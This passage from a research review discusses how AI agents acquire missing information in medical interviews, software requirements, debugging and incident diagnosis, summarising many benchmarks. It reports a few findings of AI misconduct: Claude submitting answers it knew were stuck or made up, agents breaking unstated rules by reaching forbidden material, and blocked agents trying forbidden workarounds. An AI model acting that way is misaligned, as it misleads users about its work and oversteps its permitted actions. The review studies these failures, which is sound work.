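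Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with current models. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partially replicates a different study, about how urgently ChatGPT Health tells people to seek care. It uses newer models but no human users. In its diabetic emergency case, the structured version includes a full set of laboratory results, while the patient-style versions include only a home meter reading, so the versions differ in both wording and amount of evidence.

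*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides more relevant evidence. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini, to which they described their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two asked standard questions from medical training, and two chose their own questions but had to continue for a set number of turns.

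For participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, Breda and colleagues checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. The versions with standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and the versions that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All four were more accurate than the user-led version, with 27.57% higher accuracy on average. Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain this, so real people evidently have useful facts that they don't volunteer, and a model can get many of them just by being instructed to ask. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, and the newest models may need less prompting. No version had complete information about each patient, so the study can't show how much of the acquisition gap remained after the interviews.

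### A model trained to take histories

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a system built for medical interviews. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes training the first version partly on conversations with simulated patients. A critic gave feedback on each conversation, AMIE produced a better one, and the improved conversations became training data for the next round.

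They then compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios. Trained actors played the patients and talked to both by text chat, without knowing which was which. Specialists graded AMIE's diagnoses as more accurate, whether they considered only the first diagnosis on each list or as many as ten.

AMIE could have outperformed the doctors by asking better questions or by drawing better conclusions from the answers. Tu and colleagues tested this by having AMIE diagnose the same patients from transcripts of the doctors' consultations. It did about as well as it had from its own interviews, and better than the doctors in both cases. AMIE was therefore about as good as the doctors at getting information and better at interpreting it.

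That result doesn't show that AMIE's acquisition gap was small, because AMIE and the doctors could have missed the same facts. Only a run with the complete scenario would show how much the missing facts lowered accuracy. The doctors also worked by text chat, which they rarely use for consultations, and may have asked better questions in person.

A follow-up, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, compared AMIE with 21 doctors on 100 acted cases that ran over several visits, but it mainly studied treatment. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the handicap of text chat by having AMIE and ten doctors see and hear the actors by video, again in 100 scenarios. Evaluators gave AMIE 86% of the available points for history-taking and the doctors 78%. The gap was wider for observing and examining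 the patient, where AMIE got 74% and the doctors 47%, because the doctors often kept to spoken questions while AMIE guided patients through physical tests. AMIE also made mistakes, such as failing to notice that a patient had moved the wrong knee.

AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of these cases, compared with 77% for the doctors. There was no information-given run, but because accuracy can't exceed 100%, AMIE's acquisition gap on these scenarios is at most nine points. A text-only version of AMIE scored much lower on observation and examination but diagnosed about as accurately, so the extra facts from video rarely changed the diagnosis and had low value in the first section's sense. They might matter more for illnesses that an actor can't imitate.

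### AMIE in a clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE on real patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with it by text up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched. The analysis covers the 98 patients who completed both the chat and the visit. Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records.

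AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, ranking it in the top three in 75% and first in 56%. Other doctors, who did not know which list came from whom, rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors. They considered the doctors' plans for tests and treatment more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

These results show that a model can get useful histories from real patients, at least those who took part. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and each patient needed a computer and a single main complaint. The 90% is not comparable with the 34.5% from Oxford, because Brodeur and colleagues graded AMIE's list, not what the patients concluded from it. The closest Oxford figure is the 68.6% of conversations in which a relevant condition came up, but those conversations were with general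 chatbots that had no special training in taking histories.

The comparison with the doctors doesn't isolate skill at asking questions either. The doctors could examine the patient, read the medical records and consult AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only its conversation. Some of the final diagnoses also depended on tests done after the visit. AMIE's top-diagnosis score was 56%, so its acquisition gap could be anything up to 44 points, and much of that might be due to facts that no question could have uncovered.

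Brodeur and colleagues also looked at how AMIE's working diagnoses changed during the chats. In the successful conversations, the diagnoses were already much more accurate after the first turn than in the unsuccessful ones, and they improved with further questions. In the unsuccessful conversations, further questions did not improve the diagnoses, yet AMIE's confidence rose in much the same way. A system that stops asking questions once its confidence is high would therefore often stop with the wrong diagnosis.

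Brodeur and colleagues excluded two other patients during their chats, one for a reason related to pregnancy and the other for one related to mental health. In both cases, the complaint recorded for the appointment differed from what the patient wanted to discuss, so a model working only from the appointment record would have started with the wrong problem. For the remaining patients, researchers could estimate the acquisition gap by giving the same model the doctor's notes and test results, with the diagnosis removed, and comparing its accuracy with its accuracy from the chat.

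## Writing software from incomplete requirements

A client who commissions software leaves out facts the programmer needs, but the programmer can find many of them without asking anyone. For instance, the existing code shows how the program handles dates, and the database shows which records it keeps. Other facts are known only to certain people, such as how many pupils make a school "overcrowded" in a report for the school board. A coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and write code on its own, has to look up what it can and ask about the rest.

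### Asking a colleague while coding

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, tests how AI models write software from incomplete requirements. Annotators hid three to five facts in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks. Some facts are missing, as when a question about "quick pit stops" in motor racing doesn't define "quick". Others are ambiguous, such as which countries count as the Middle East. The rest are contradictory, as when a request for statistics on northern California names schools in the south.

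The agent can ask questions, and Llama 3.3 70B answers in the role of a human colleague. The colleague reveals a hidden fact if a question targets it, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

An agent discovers most of the gaps only after it has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained about 61% of the hidden facts when it could open the databases, but 11% when it could only read the database questions. For example, an agent has to see that a database has seven rating columns before it can ask which one is the "overall" rating.

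Elfeki and colleagues score the asking separately from the finished work. Recall is the share of hidden facts that the agent obtains, and precision is the share of its questions that target a hidden fact. The score for asking, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low. An agent that finds four of five hidden facts by asking 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision. The ordinary average is 44%, but Ask-F1 is only 14.5%, so an agent can't get a good score by asking about everything.

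The table shows Elfeki and colleagues' results for four models from early 2026. A task counts as solved if the model gets it right in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | All facts given | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
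| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The acquisition gaps run from 51 to 81 points, far larger than those in the medical benchmarks. On database queries, the four models scored within five points of each other when they had all the facts and up to 34 points apart when they had to ask. The two GPT models scored the same with the facts given, but GPT-5.4 solved three times as many tasks as GPT-5.3 Codex when both had to ask. On programming, Gemini beat Claude by almost 16 points with the facts given but fell behind when they had to ask, solving about 8 tasks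 to Claude's 14, a difference that could be due to chance.

A high Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee good results. On programming, both GPT models had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude but solved fewer tasks. Their questions were more often on target, which saved the colleague time, but the models still lacked the facts they hadn't asked about.

Elfeki and colleagues also sorted more than 3,600 failed attempts by type. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on wrong beliefs without noticing that information was missing. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find places with "stable economic conditions". The documentation explicitly stated that the database had no column for economic resilience, but the model wrote a query that used one. Gemini asked the most questions on the database tasks, 6.6 per task, but many were too broad to get an answer.

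Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report that, when Claude had nobody to ask, it did this in 9 of the 20 database failures (45%) in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When it could ask, the figure was 8 out of 20, so the behaviour is real but the sample is small.

### Why several missing facts compound

Elfeki and colleagues designed each task so that a solution needs every hidden fact, which makes the gap much larger than the recall figures suggest. If a task has k hidden facts and an agent finds each one independently with probability r, it finds them all with probability r^k. For example, an agent that finds each of four facts with probability 0.6 finds all four in 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of tasks. In the first section's formula, r^k is q, the chance of learning what decides the answer.

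Small improvements in asking therefore have large effects. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.8 triples the chance of finding all four facts, from 13% to 41%. The agent would need an r of 0.974 to find all four in 90% of tasks.

Claude's results on database queries roughly fit this account. It found 61.2% of the facts, and the tasks have four on average, so it should find all of them in about 14% of attempts. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one finds them all is 36%, and Claude solved 39.3% of the tasks. The same calculation gives 33% for Gemini, which solved 35.3%. The fit is partly luck, since three attempts at one task are not independent and having the facts doesn't guarantee a correct query.

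The calculation predicts that GPT-5.4, with a recall of 22.7%, would solve less than 1% of the database tasks, but it solved 17.3%. It must have found nearly all the information for a few tasks and little or none for most. An agent that learns everything about a quarter of its tasks and nothing about the rest can finish that quarter, but it has the same average recall as an agent that learns a quarter of the facts about every task and finishes none.

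### How much of the gap comes from the test

Elfeki and colleagues kept only tasks that models solved at most 5% of the time without asking and that at least one model could usually solve with all the facts. This puts the formula's guessing baseline near zero and makes the score with all the facts high, so the gap is as large as it can be for a given quality of asking. GPT-5.3 Codex's 5.3% on database queries is about what a model could score by guessing under this rule.

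They also rejected any hidden fact that an experienced developer could guess, such as retrying a failed connection three times. Real requests leave out many such details, and an agent that fills them in silently is doing what the client wants. The gaps in the table therefore measure the effect of missing facts that are both necessary and impossible to guess, but not how often such facts are missing in ordinary work.

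The simulated colleague is also stricter than most real ones. It rejects questions that are too broad and reveals at most one fact per question, even if the question covers two. It sometimes rejects good questions too. In a check against human judgments, it recognised 91% of the questions that deserved an answer. At that rate, an agent that asked the right four questions would get all four answers only 69% of the time, unless it rephrased the rejected ones.

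Some newer models do far better on these tasks. Muse Wonder 1.0 ranks first on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, solving 79.7% of tasks when it had to ask. Claude Fable 5.2 is second with 77.3%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 65.3%. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, because Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% across both kinds of task in the paper. On the leaderboard, the best score is now about twice that of Opus 4.6, and Muse Wonder's acquisition gap can be at most about 20 points. However, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32.3%, less than the 39.7% solved by the older GPT-5.5.

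Instructions make a large difference too. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% with its default settings. When given an extra tool for asking questions and told that it would fail if it didn't ask, it asked almost ten times as many questions and solved 53%. Evidently, GPT-5.5 could already ask useful questions, but the default setup discouraged it from doing so.

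The best instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, raised its score only from 3% to 15%. The largest gain came from no longer letting it skip a question when it believed the code contained the answer. Trinh and colleagues conclude that no single set of instructions suits every tool. Even with the best setups, agents scored well below what they achieved with full information. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three hidden facts, so the results don't show whether an agent instructed to ask questions would ask unnecessary ones when a client's request was complete.

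### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also tried to train a model to ask better questions through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. They used Qwen3 32B, which is much weaker than the four models in the table. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a hidden fact and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of hidden facts it had found, such as 0.75 for finding three out of four.

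This reward favours asking questions and includes nothing for solving the task. In a task with four hidden facts, a successful question earns 0.55 (0.3 plus 0.25) and a failed one loses 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of success is above about 15%.

Elfeki and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 programming tasks, then tested them on 30 unseen tasks of each kind.

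| Tested on | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Programming | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The copy trained only on programming also got better at asking about databases, reaching an Ask-F1 of about 30%. The copy trained only on databases reached about 12% on programming. Training on the other kind of task gave a little under half the benefit of training on the same kind. Elfeki and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that asking is a general skill. They say the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve on its own.

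That reading is plausible, but the same simulated colleague answered questions in training and in both tests, and every task had several hidden facts. The model could therefore have learned that asking usually helps and that this colleague responds well to narrow questions, without getting better at noticing what it doesn't know. A test with a different answerer, or with some complete requests mixed in, would help separate these explanations.

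The number of solved tasks is also small. On 30 test tasks, a rise from 11% to 24% is about four extra tasks, and a rise from 1% to 7% is about two. The gains in asking are more convincing than the gains in finished work. The trained model still solved fewer database tasks than Claude or Gemini did without this training.

### Commissions from real clients

HiL-Bench removes facts from complete tasks, whereas real clients start with an incomplete idea. *SWE-CLAR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each paying at least $4,000. It drew on the original requests and on recorded conversations between client and freelancer, which show what the client turned out to want.

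The agent receives the incomplete request and some starting files. It may inspect the files and question a simulated client with no time limit, but it must finish asking questions before it starts building. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client, and a second copy checks each reply for accuracy before the agent sees it. The agent then builds the software alone, and the job counts as a success only if the software passes every test.

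GPT-6 Astra scored highest of nine models with 67%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. GLM-5.3 Flash scored lowest with 39%. The margin of error is about nine points, so the order at the top is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra may also have had an advantage because it extracted the requirements from the conversations and helped write the tests.

For two of the models, Li and colleagues ran all three versions that a proper measurement of the gap requires.

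| Model | No questions | Own questions | Complete requirements | Acquisition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 32 |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the performance GPT-5.6 Luna lost when the request was incomplete, and 52% of what GLM-5.3 Flash lost. In HiL-Bench, the four models in the table recovered between 2% and 43% of the loss, if we take the guessing baseline as zero.

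Part of the reason is that SWE-Clar instructs the agent to clarify the requirements before it builds anything, and to check details such as the software's inputs and outputs. In HiL-Bench, the agent has to interrupt its own work to ask, when a plausible guess would let it carry on. SWE-Clar's client also shares more than HiL-Bench's colleague. The client refuses a request for the entire specification, but if the agent asks how one part of the program should work, a single reply can cover all the inputs, outputs and conditions for that part. The colleague would turn down many such questions as too broad. The client also corrects any wrong assumption in the agent's proposals.

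The models tested on SWE-Clar are also newer, which may matter as much as the rules. GPT-6 Astra scores 65% on the HiL-Bench leaderboard and 67% on SWE-Clar. GLM-5.3 Flash scores 56% on HiL-Bench and 39% on SWE-Clar, though HiL-Bench gives it three attempts at each task. So SWE-Clar isn't simply the easier test, even if its rules make asking easier.

Missing facts lowered scores more than using a cheaper model did. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75% with the complete requirements, at least as well as GPT-6 Astra did when it had to ask. In the runs with questions, Luna cost about 10 cents per job and Astra $5.39. A client who can write a full specification may therefore get as much from Luna as from Astra, though writing it could easily cost more than the $5 saved.

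Missed requirements compound in these jobs too. Each job has about five requirements that the tests check, and missing one is enough to fail. Without asking questions, GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the requirements but completed only 6% of the jobs. When it asked questions, it met 82.7% and completed 49%. Even GPT-6 Astra, which met 88.5% of the requirements, failed a third of the jobs.

### Asking early and using the answers

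Li and colleagues also let the same two models ask questions throughout the work. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%, even though an agent learns more about what it needs as it builds.

Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. When they quizzed the agents about the requirements, those that could ask questions throughout did worse, which fits this explanation. Those agents could also have done worse because they put off asking and committed to a design too early. Either way, the harm came from how the agents used their freedom to ask, since they could have asked all their questions first.

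This seems to conflict with HiL-Bench, where most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. But agents in SWE-Clar can read the files before asking anything, and Claude also found most of the gaps in HiL-Bench by reading the database. Both results favour an agent that reads the available files or data first, then asks questions before it starts building.

The agents in SWE-Clar still ended the conversation too soon. By then they had fully obtained, on average, between 34% and 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. Their finished software met many more, which suggests that they inferred the others from partial answers and the files. HiL-Bench's rules exclude facts that an agent could infer this way.

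The agents' programs didn't always reflect the client's answers, even when those answers were complete. When Li and colleagues quizzed the agents about requirements that the client had fully explained, 3% to 6% of the agents' answers were wrong and others were incomplete. In one job, GPT-5.6 Luna made a mistake that better questions would not have prevented. It correctly explained that the software should report an error for malformed records and return an empty result for a valid but empty history. But its code converted one kind of malformed record into an empty list, and so returned an empty result instead of reporting an error.

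Real clients would probably be harder to work with than the simulated one, which has every requirement from the start, never changes them and is always available. In the original conversations, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter. That supports asking early, but the rest came up later, and some clients may have discovered what they wanted only when they saw a draft.

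### Missing goals, context and constraints

HiL-Bench and SWE-Clar count all missing requirements alike. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them into three kinds: the goal (what the agent should produce), the context (what it needs to know to produce it), and the constraints (what it may and may not do along the way). The benchmark has a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder or compiling a sales report, and other versions in which one kind of information is ambiguous or missing.

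A version with a missing goal might name a file without specifying what to do with it. One with missing context might call for the sales report without specifying which source is authoritative. One with missing constraints might omit the rule against opening certain private records. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four agent programs, three times each, for 20,160 runs in total. They checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the constraints in the complete version.

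| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that lacked the goal or the context usually failed to finish. Those that lacked context also used more computation, probably because they searched possible sources for it. Agents that lacked the constraints finished as often as agents with complete requirements, but none of their finished runs met the constraints.

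An agent can hardly obey a rule it was never told, and Huang and colleagues made violations likely by giving the agents tools that reach forbidden material. The result of zero therefore doesn't measure how often agents break unstated rules in everyday use. But it does show why missing constraints are dangerous. The client may not notice that the agent broke a rule, because the finished task looks fine, whereas a missing goal tends to leave the work visibly undone.

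The differences from the complete version are not strictly acquisition gaps, because no one answered the agents' questions. An agent that sensibly stopped to ask was counted as not having finished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked something and replaced its result with the average for the complete version of the same task. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the client's reply would supply everything that was missing.

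With this credit, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing and from 19.4% to 29.1% when context is missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints are missing. Since agents succeed about three quarters of the time when given complete requirements, they must have asked in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints, compared with roughly a third or more of those with a missing goal. Agents soon notice a problem when they lack a goal, but they can't tell from the work itself that a constraint is missing.

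The rankings also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the best two of the five models on the complete tasks but the worst two on the incomplete ones, where they averaged 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest average on the incomplete tasks, at 24.8%. The order of the models stayed the same when Huang and colleagues gave credit for questions, which suggests that the GPT models did not rank last because they stopped to ask.

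## Debugging from source code and in running systems

Debugging means finding the cause of a fault in a program. Unlike learning a client's unstated requirements, this may not require asking anyone. Sometimes reading the code is enough. In other cases, the cause depends on what happened while the system was running, such as which of two processes reached a record first, and that can't be determined from the code.

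### Finding a fault by reading the code

*Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from running a program when they already have its full source code. The team planted 610 faults in 144 short Python solutions to programming puzzles. Each fault was a one-line change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. Models may have seen the published solutions in training, so the team also rewrote the faulty programs in up to five ways without changing their behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or restructuring loops.

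The model received the puzzle's description and the faulty program, and had to name the faulty line. In the first setting, it could only read them. In the second, it could also run the program or use a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and shows its variables' values. The third setting offered the same tools and added an instruction in the prompt to use them before deciding.

| Model | Programs | Reading only | Tools optional | Tools encouraged |
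|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Original | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Rewritten | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | Original | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 | Rewritten | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Original | 98.2% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Rewritten | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |

The largest gain from encouraging tool use was 2.1 points, on the rewritten programs, where it also led to 15 to 27 times as many tokens being used (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

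GPT-6 Luna lost 36.5 points in Hx2Dx Arena when it had to question the patient, but it loses almost nothing here because the test provides all the information needed. The model gets the code and a description of what the program should do, so a careful enough reader can work out anything that running the program would show. In the first section's formula, the deciding fact would be how the program behaves when it runs. On the rewritten programs, Luna scores 96.7% without that fact (g) and 98.8% with it (s), so it would lose only 2.1 points even if it never ran anything.

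The tools mostly corrected mistakes in reasoning. Two of the rewrites wrapped conditions in double negations, which are harmless but look suspicious. In about 70% of their new errors on those rewrites, Luna and Qwen blamed such a condition, and running the program would have shown that the condition worked. GPT-6.1 Sol had hardly any mistakes to correct, so it gained nothing from running a test script on 98% of the rewritten programs when the tools were optional.

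Most of these programs have fewer than 20 lines, and the prompt told the model that each contained exactly one fault, so the model never had to determine whether a program was faulty. Daxerer and colleagues warn that the results don't carry over directly to large projects or incomplete specifications.

Access to a debugger used to affect repair rates more, and sometimes lowered them. In tests with *debug-gym* (2025), a practice environment for debugging agents, it lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of reasoning models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Max repaired 25.7% of one set of faulty programs when it operated a debugger directly, and 58.9% when a language model simulated the debugger's replies. It repaired 67.9% when it used a debugger through software that blocked invalid commands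 and shortened the output. A source of information can lower the score of a model that handles it badly, as with the MediQ models that did worse when they could ask questions.

### Eight database incidents

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows the coding agent Claude Code through eight incidents over ten days in a system that sends marketing messages for a large technology company. The agent could read all of the roughly 406,000 lines of code, but it saw little of the running system. It could search some of the logs and write database queries, but an engineer had to run the queries, and by then the problem might have passed.

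Five of the incidents arose only when many processes ran at once. In all five, the agent announced a cause and later withdrew it. It withdrew nothing in the other three, although in one of them its first fix only relieved the symptom.

| Incident | What the agent could not get | What it missed or misread | Withdrew a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program ran out of memory | Nothing | Nothing | No |
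| Summary timed out waiting for a record | Live view of locks | Nothing | Yes |
| Unlocking failed silently | Live view of locks | Code that contradicted its first guess | Yes |
| Queue saved too early | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Campaign vanished from a screen | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| Messages went out too slowly | Live figures on throughput | A limit in the settings files | Yes, six times |
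| Records deleted during an update | A clear sign of which system it was in | An old problem, taken for the current one | Yes |
| Faulty retry after a deadlock | The full deadlock report | What undoing a change would erase | Yes |

A lock reserves a database record so that two processes can't change it at the same time. In a deadlock, two processes each wait for something the other has locked. The database server kept a full report of which process was waiting for which, but the agent could read only the application's log, which contained only the first part of the report. That part showed that a deadlock had happened, but the agent had to guess how it happened.

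Wrong guesses were slow to test because the team usually had to release a new version of the software, which took about twelve minutes, and then watch what happened. The agent eventually reached a correct diagnosis each time.

Pinto concludes that access limited the agent more than reasoning did. The count only weakly supports that ranking, since missing access affected five incidents and the agent's own errors affected four of the same five. In those four, the agent could have reached the information that refuted its guess. When investigating the slow messages, it proposed and dropped six causes before it checked a limit in the project's settings files. It couldn't have seen from the files that the system was hitting the limit, but it had tested other settings by changing them and could have tested this one the same way.

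Some of the missing access may also have been available on request. Over the ten days, the agent wrote 28 database queries for the engineer to run, 25 of them for the incident with the deleted records. More queries might have helped with the other incidents, though probably not with locks that vanish within moments.

The cases are few and come from one system and one team. Pinto directed the agent as part of his job and classified its errors alone. An open-weights DeepSeek model served about 79% of the calls and Claude Opus about 17%, so a stronger model might have avoided some of the mistakes. Measuring an acquisition gap would require replaying the incidents with full access, which nobody did.

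### Lacking access and failing to look

An agent lacks access to a fact when nobody recorded it or when security rules stop the agent from reading it. It fails to look when it could have got the fact but didn't. Both lower q, the chance of learning the deciding fact, but only failing to look is a weakness of the model, because even a better model can't read a report it has no permission to open.

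A test can isolate failures to look for evidence by ensuring that the evidence is always available. For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) caused 754 faults in two cloud systems, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and recorded each system's responses to a wide range of diagnostic requests. They kept a case only if the recordings contained all the evidence needed for the diagnosis. Each agent chose its own requests and received the recorded responses, so every model investigated the same incidents.

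The best scores among eleven models were 78% on the shop and 68% on the ticket service. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the full evidence in 33.1% of the shop cases and 29.4% of the ticket service cases. Some of these answers were probably guesses, since the agent gets a list of possible components and faults. But full evidence has to cover every step from symptom to cause, and an agent can have good grounds for an answer before it has checked them all.

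Agents can also ignore an entire source. In *DataTrace* (2026), a test of finding faults in data systems, GPT-5 opened a readable list of reported incidents in 3.5% of runs, and GPT-5 mini never did. Removing another log that might have contained the same information raised GPT-5's rate only to 5.9%. GPT-5 did use the list once the prompt mentioned it, much as Codex asked far more questions on HiL-Bench tasks once its instructions changed. These are old models, and newer ones may explore more widely without a reminder.

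Agents can also reach the right place and still get the diagnosis wrong. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 investigations of failures in systems built from many small services. In one, the agent reached the faulty service but never checked its measurements, then went back to the symptom and blamed a service that was only affected by the fault. The team then built an add-on that checks whether a diagnosis rests on evidence. It raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points in every combination of model and agent program they tried, so many of these errors were avoidable with the access the agents already had.

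Other agents find the evidence but disregard it. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on live systems and sometimes adds unrelated disturbances. In several cases, an agent investigating a disturbance found evidence of the real fault and disregarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance.

### Supplying the evidence

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) has the closest thing to a matched comparison for running systems. It uses OpenRCA, a set of 335 failures from a bank, a telecoms company and an online market. Each case comes with half an hour of measurements and other records, far too much for a model to read directly. The model has to name some combination of the faulty component, the reason and the time, and an answer counts as correct only if every requested part is right.

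| How the model got its evidence | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3.7 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote code to search the raw records | 13.1% | 13.4% |
| Received samples of measurements that engineers had chosen | 14.6% | 15.2% |
| Received summaries prepared by software | 43.9% | 40.6% |

The summaries raised accuracy by 31 points for DeepSeek and 27 for Qwen. An acquisition gap can't account for all of this gain, because the software also does part of the diagnosis. It identifies abnormal measurements, lists possible reasons for each, and supplies the time of the fault, which the model would otherwise have to work out. The model also still does a little searching, because it keeps some tools for looking up further details.

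The samples that engineers had chosen added less than two points, though they should have helped a lot if the models' main problem had been knowing where to look. The samples still consisted of raw numbers, which language models read poorly, and the models had to answer in one go.

Even with the summaries, both models got more than half of the cases wrong. Among the single-cause failures that the model got wrong, the summaries left out the faulty component only 22.5% of the time. More often the model picked a component that showed the effects of the fault, or chose the wrong reason. In the formula, s is nearly 1 for the short Python programs but below 0.5 here. Even perfect searching would therefore leave most of these failures undiagnosed.

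Knowledge of the particular system accounts for some of the rest. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, gave GPT-5.2 the same prepared evidence with and without a set of rules for interpreting it. They derived the rules from solved failures in one half of the online market, and the rules raised the model's score on the other half from 14.1% to 35.9%. An engineer who has run a system for years knows such rules, and a model that lacks them can seem to investigate poorly even when it has all the evidence.

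### Stopping too early and persisting too long

An agent that lacks access should notice this and ask someone for help. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took 102 solvable repair tasks and introduced obstacles, such as making the source files impossible to edit. For each obstacle that only a person could remove, they defined what an agent must have seen to know that it was stuck. An agent could then err by giving up before it had seen that evidence or by continuing long afterwards.

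Almost all the errors came from agents continuing after they had enough evidence to know that they were stuck. Across eight models, agents collected this evidence in 98.6% of runs, after about seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used the whole budget of 80 steps. Only 1.34% of runs stopped before the agent had the evidence. Some agents also tried forbidden workarounds, always after they had collected the evidence.

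The apparent conflict with the database incidents, where the agent settled on causes too soon, comes from a difference in feedback. A refused edit produces an error message, but an agent diagnosing a slow database doesn't learn that its explanation is wrong until the fix fails. These agents had the deciding fact and didn't act on it, so the problem here is in using information.

When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the task to a person, with instructions for using it, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, so the team tried automatic reminders that appeared once the evidence was available. On a separate set of blocked tasks, its rate of requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. The agent could continue when a request led to the obstacle being removed, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

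The tool also caused a few agents to give up too early. In ten runs, nine of them with GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed over the task because of a temporary fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts.

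## Planning and web research from incomplete requests

An agent that plans deliveries from outdated records gets no error message. The plan looks finished and fails only when a driver tries to follow it. Tang and colleagues, whose regret score came up in the first section, built the Ask2Decide benchmark (November 2026) around this problem. It contains 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans and scheduling nurses.

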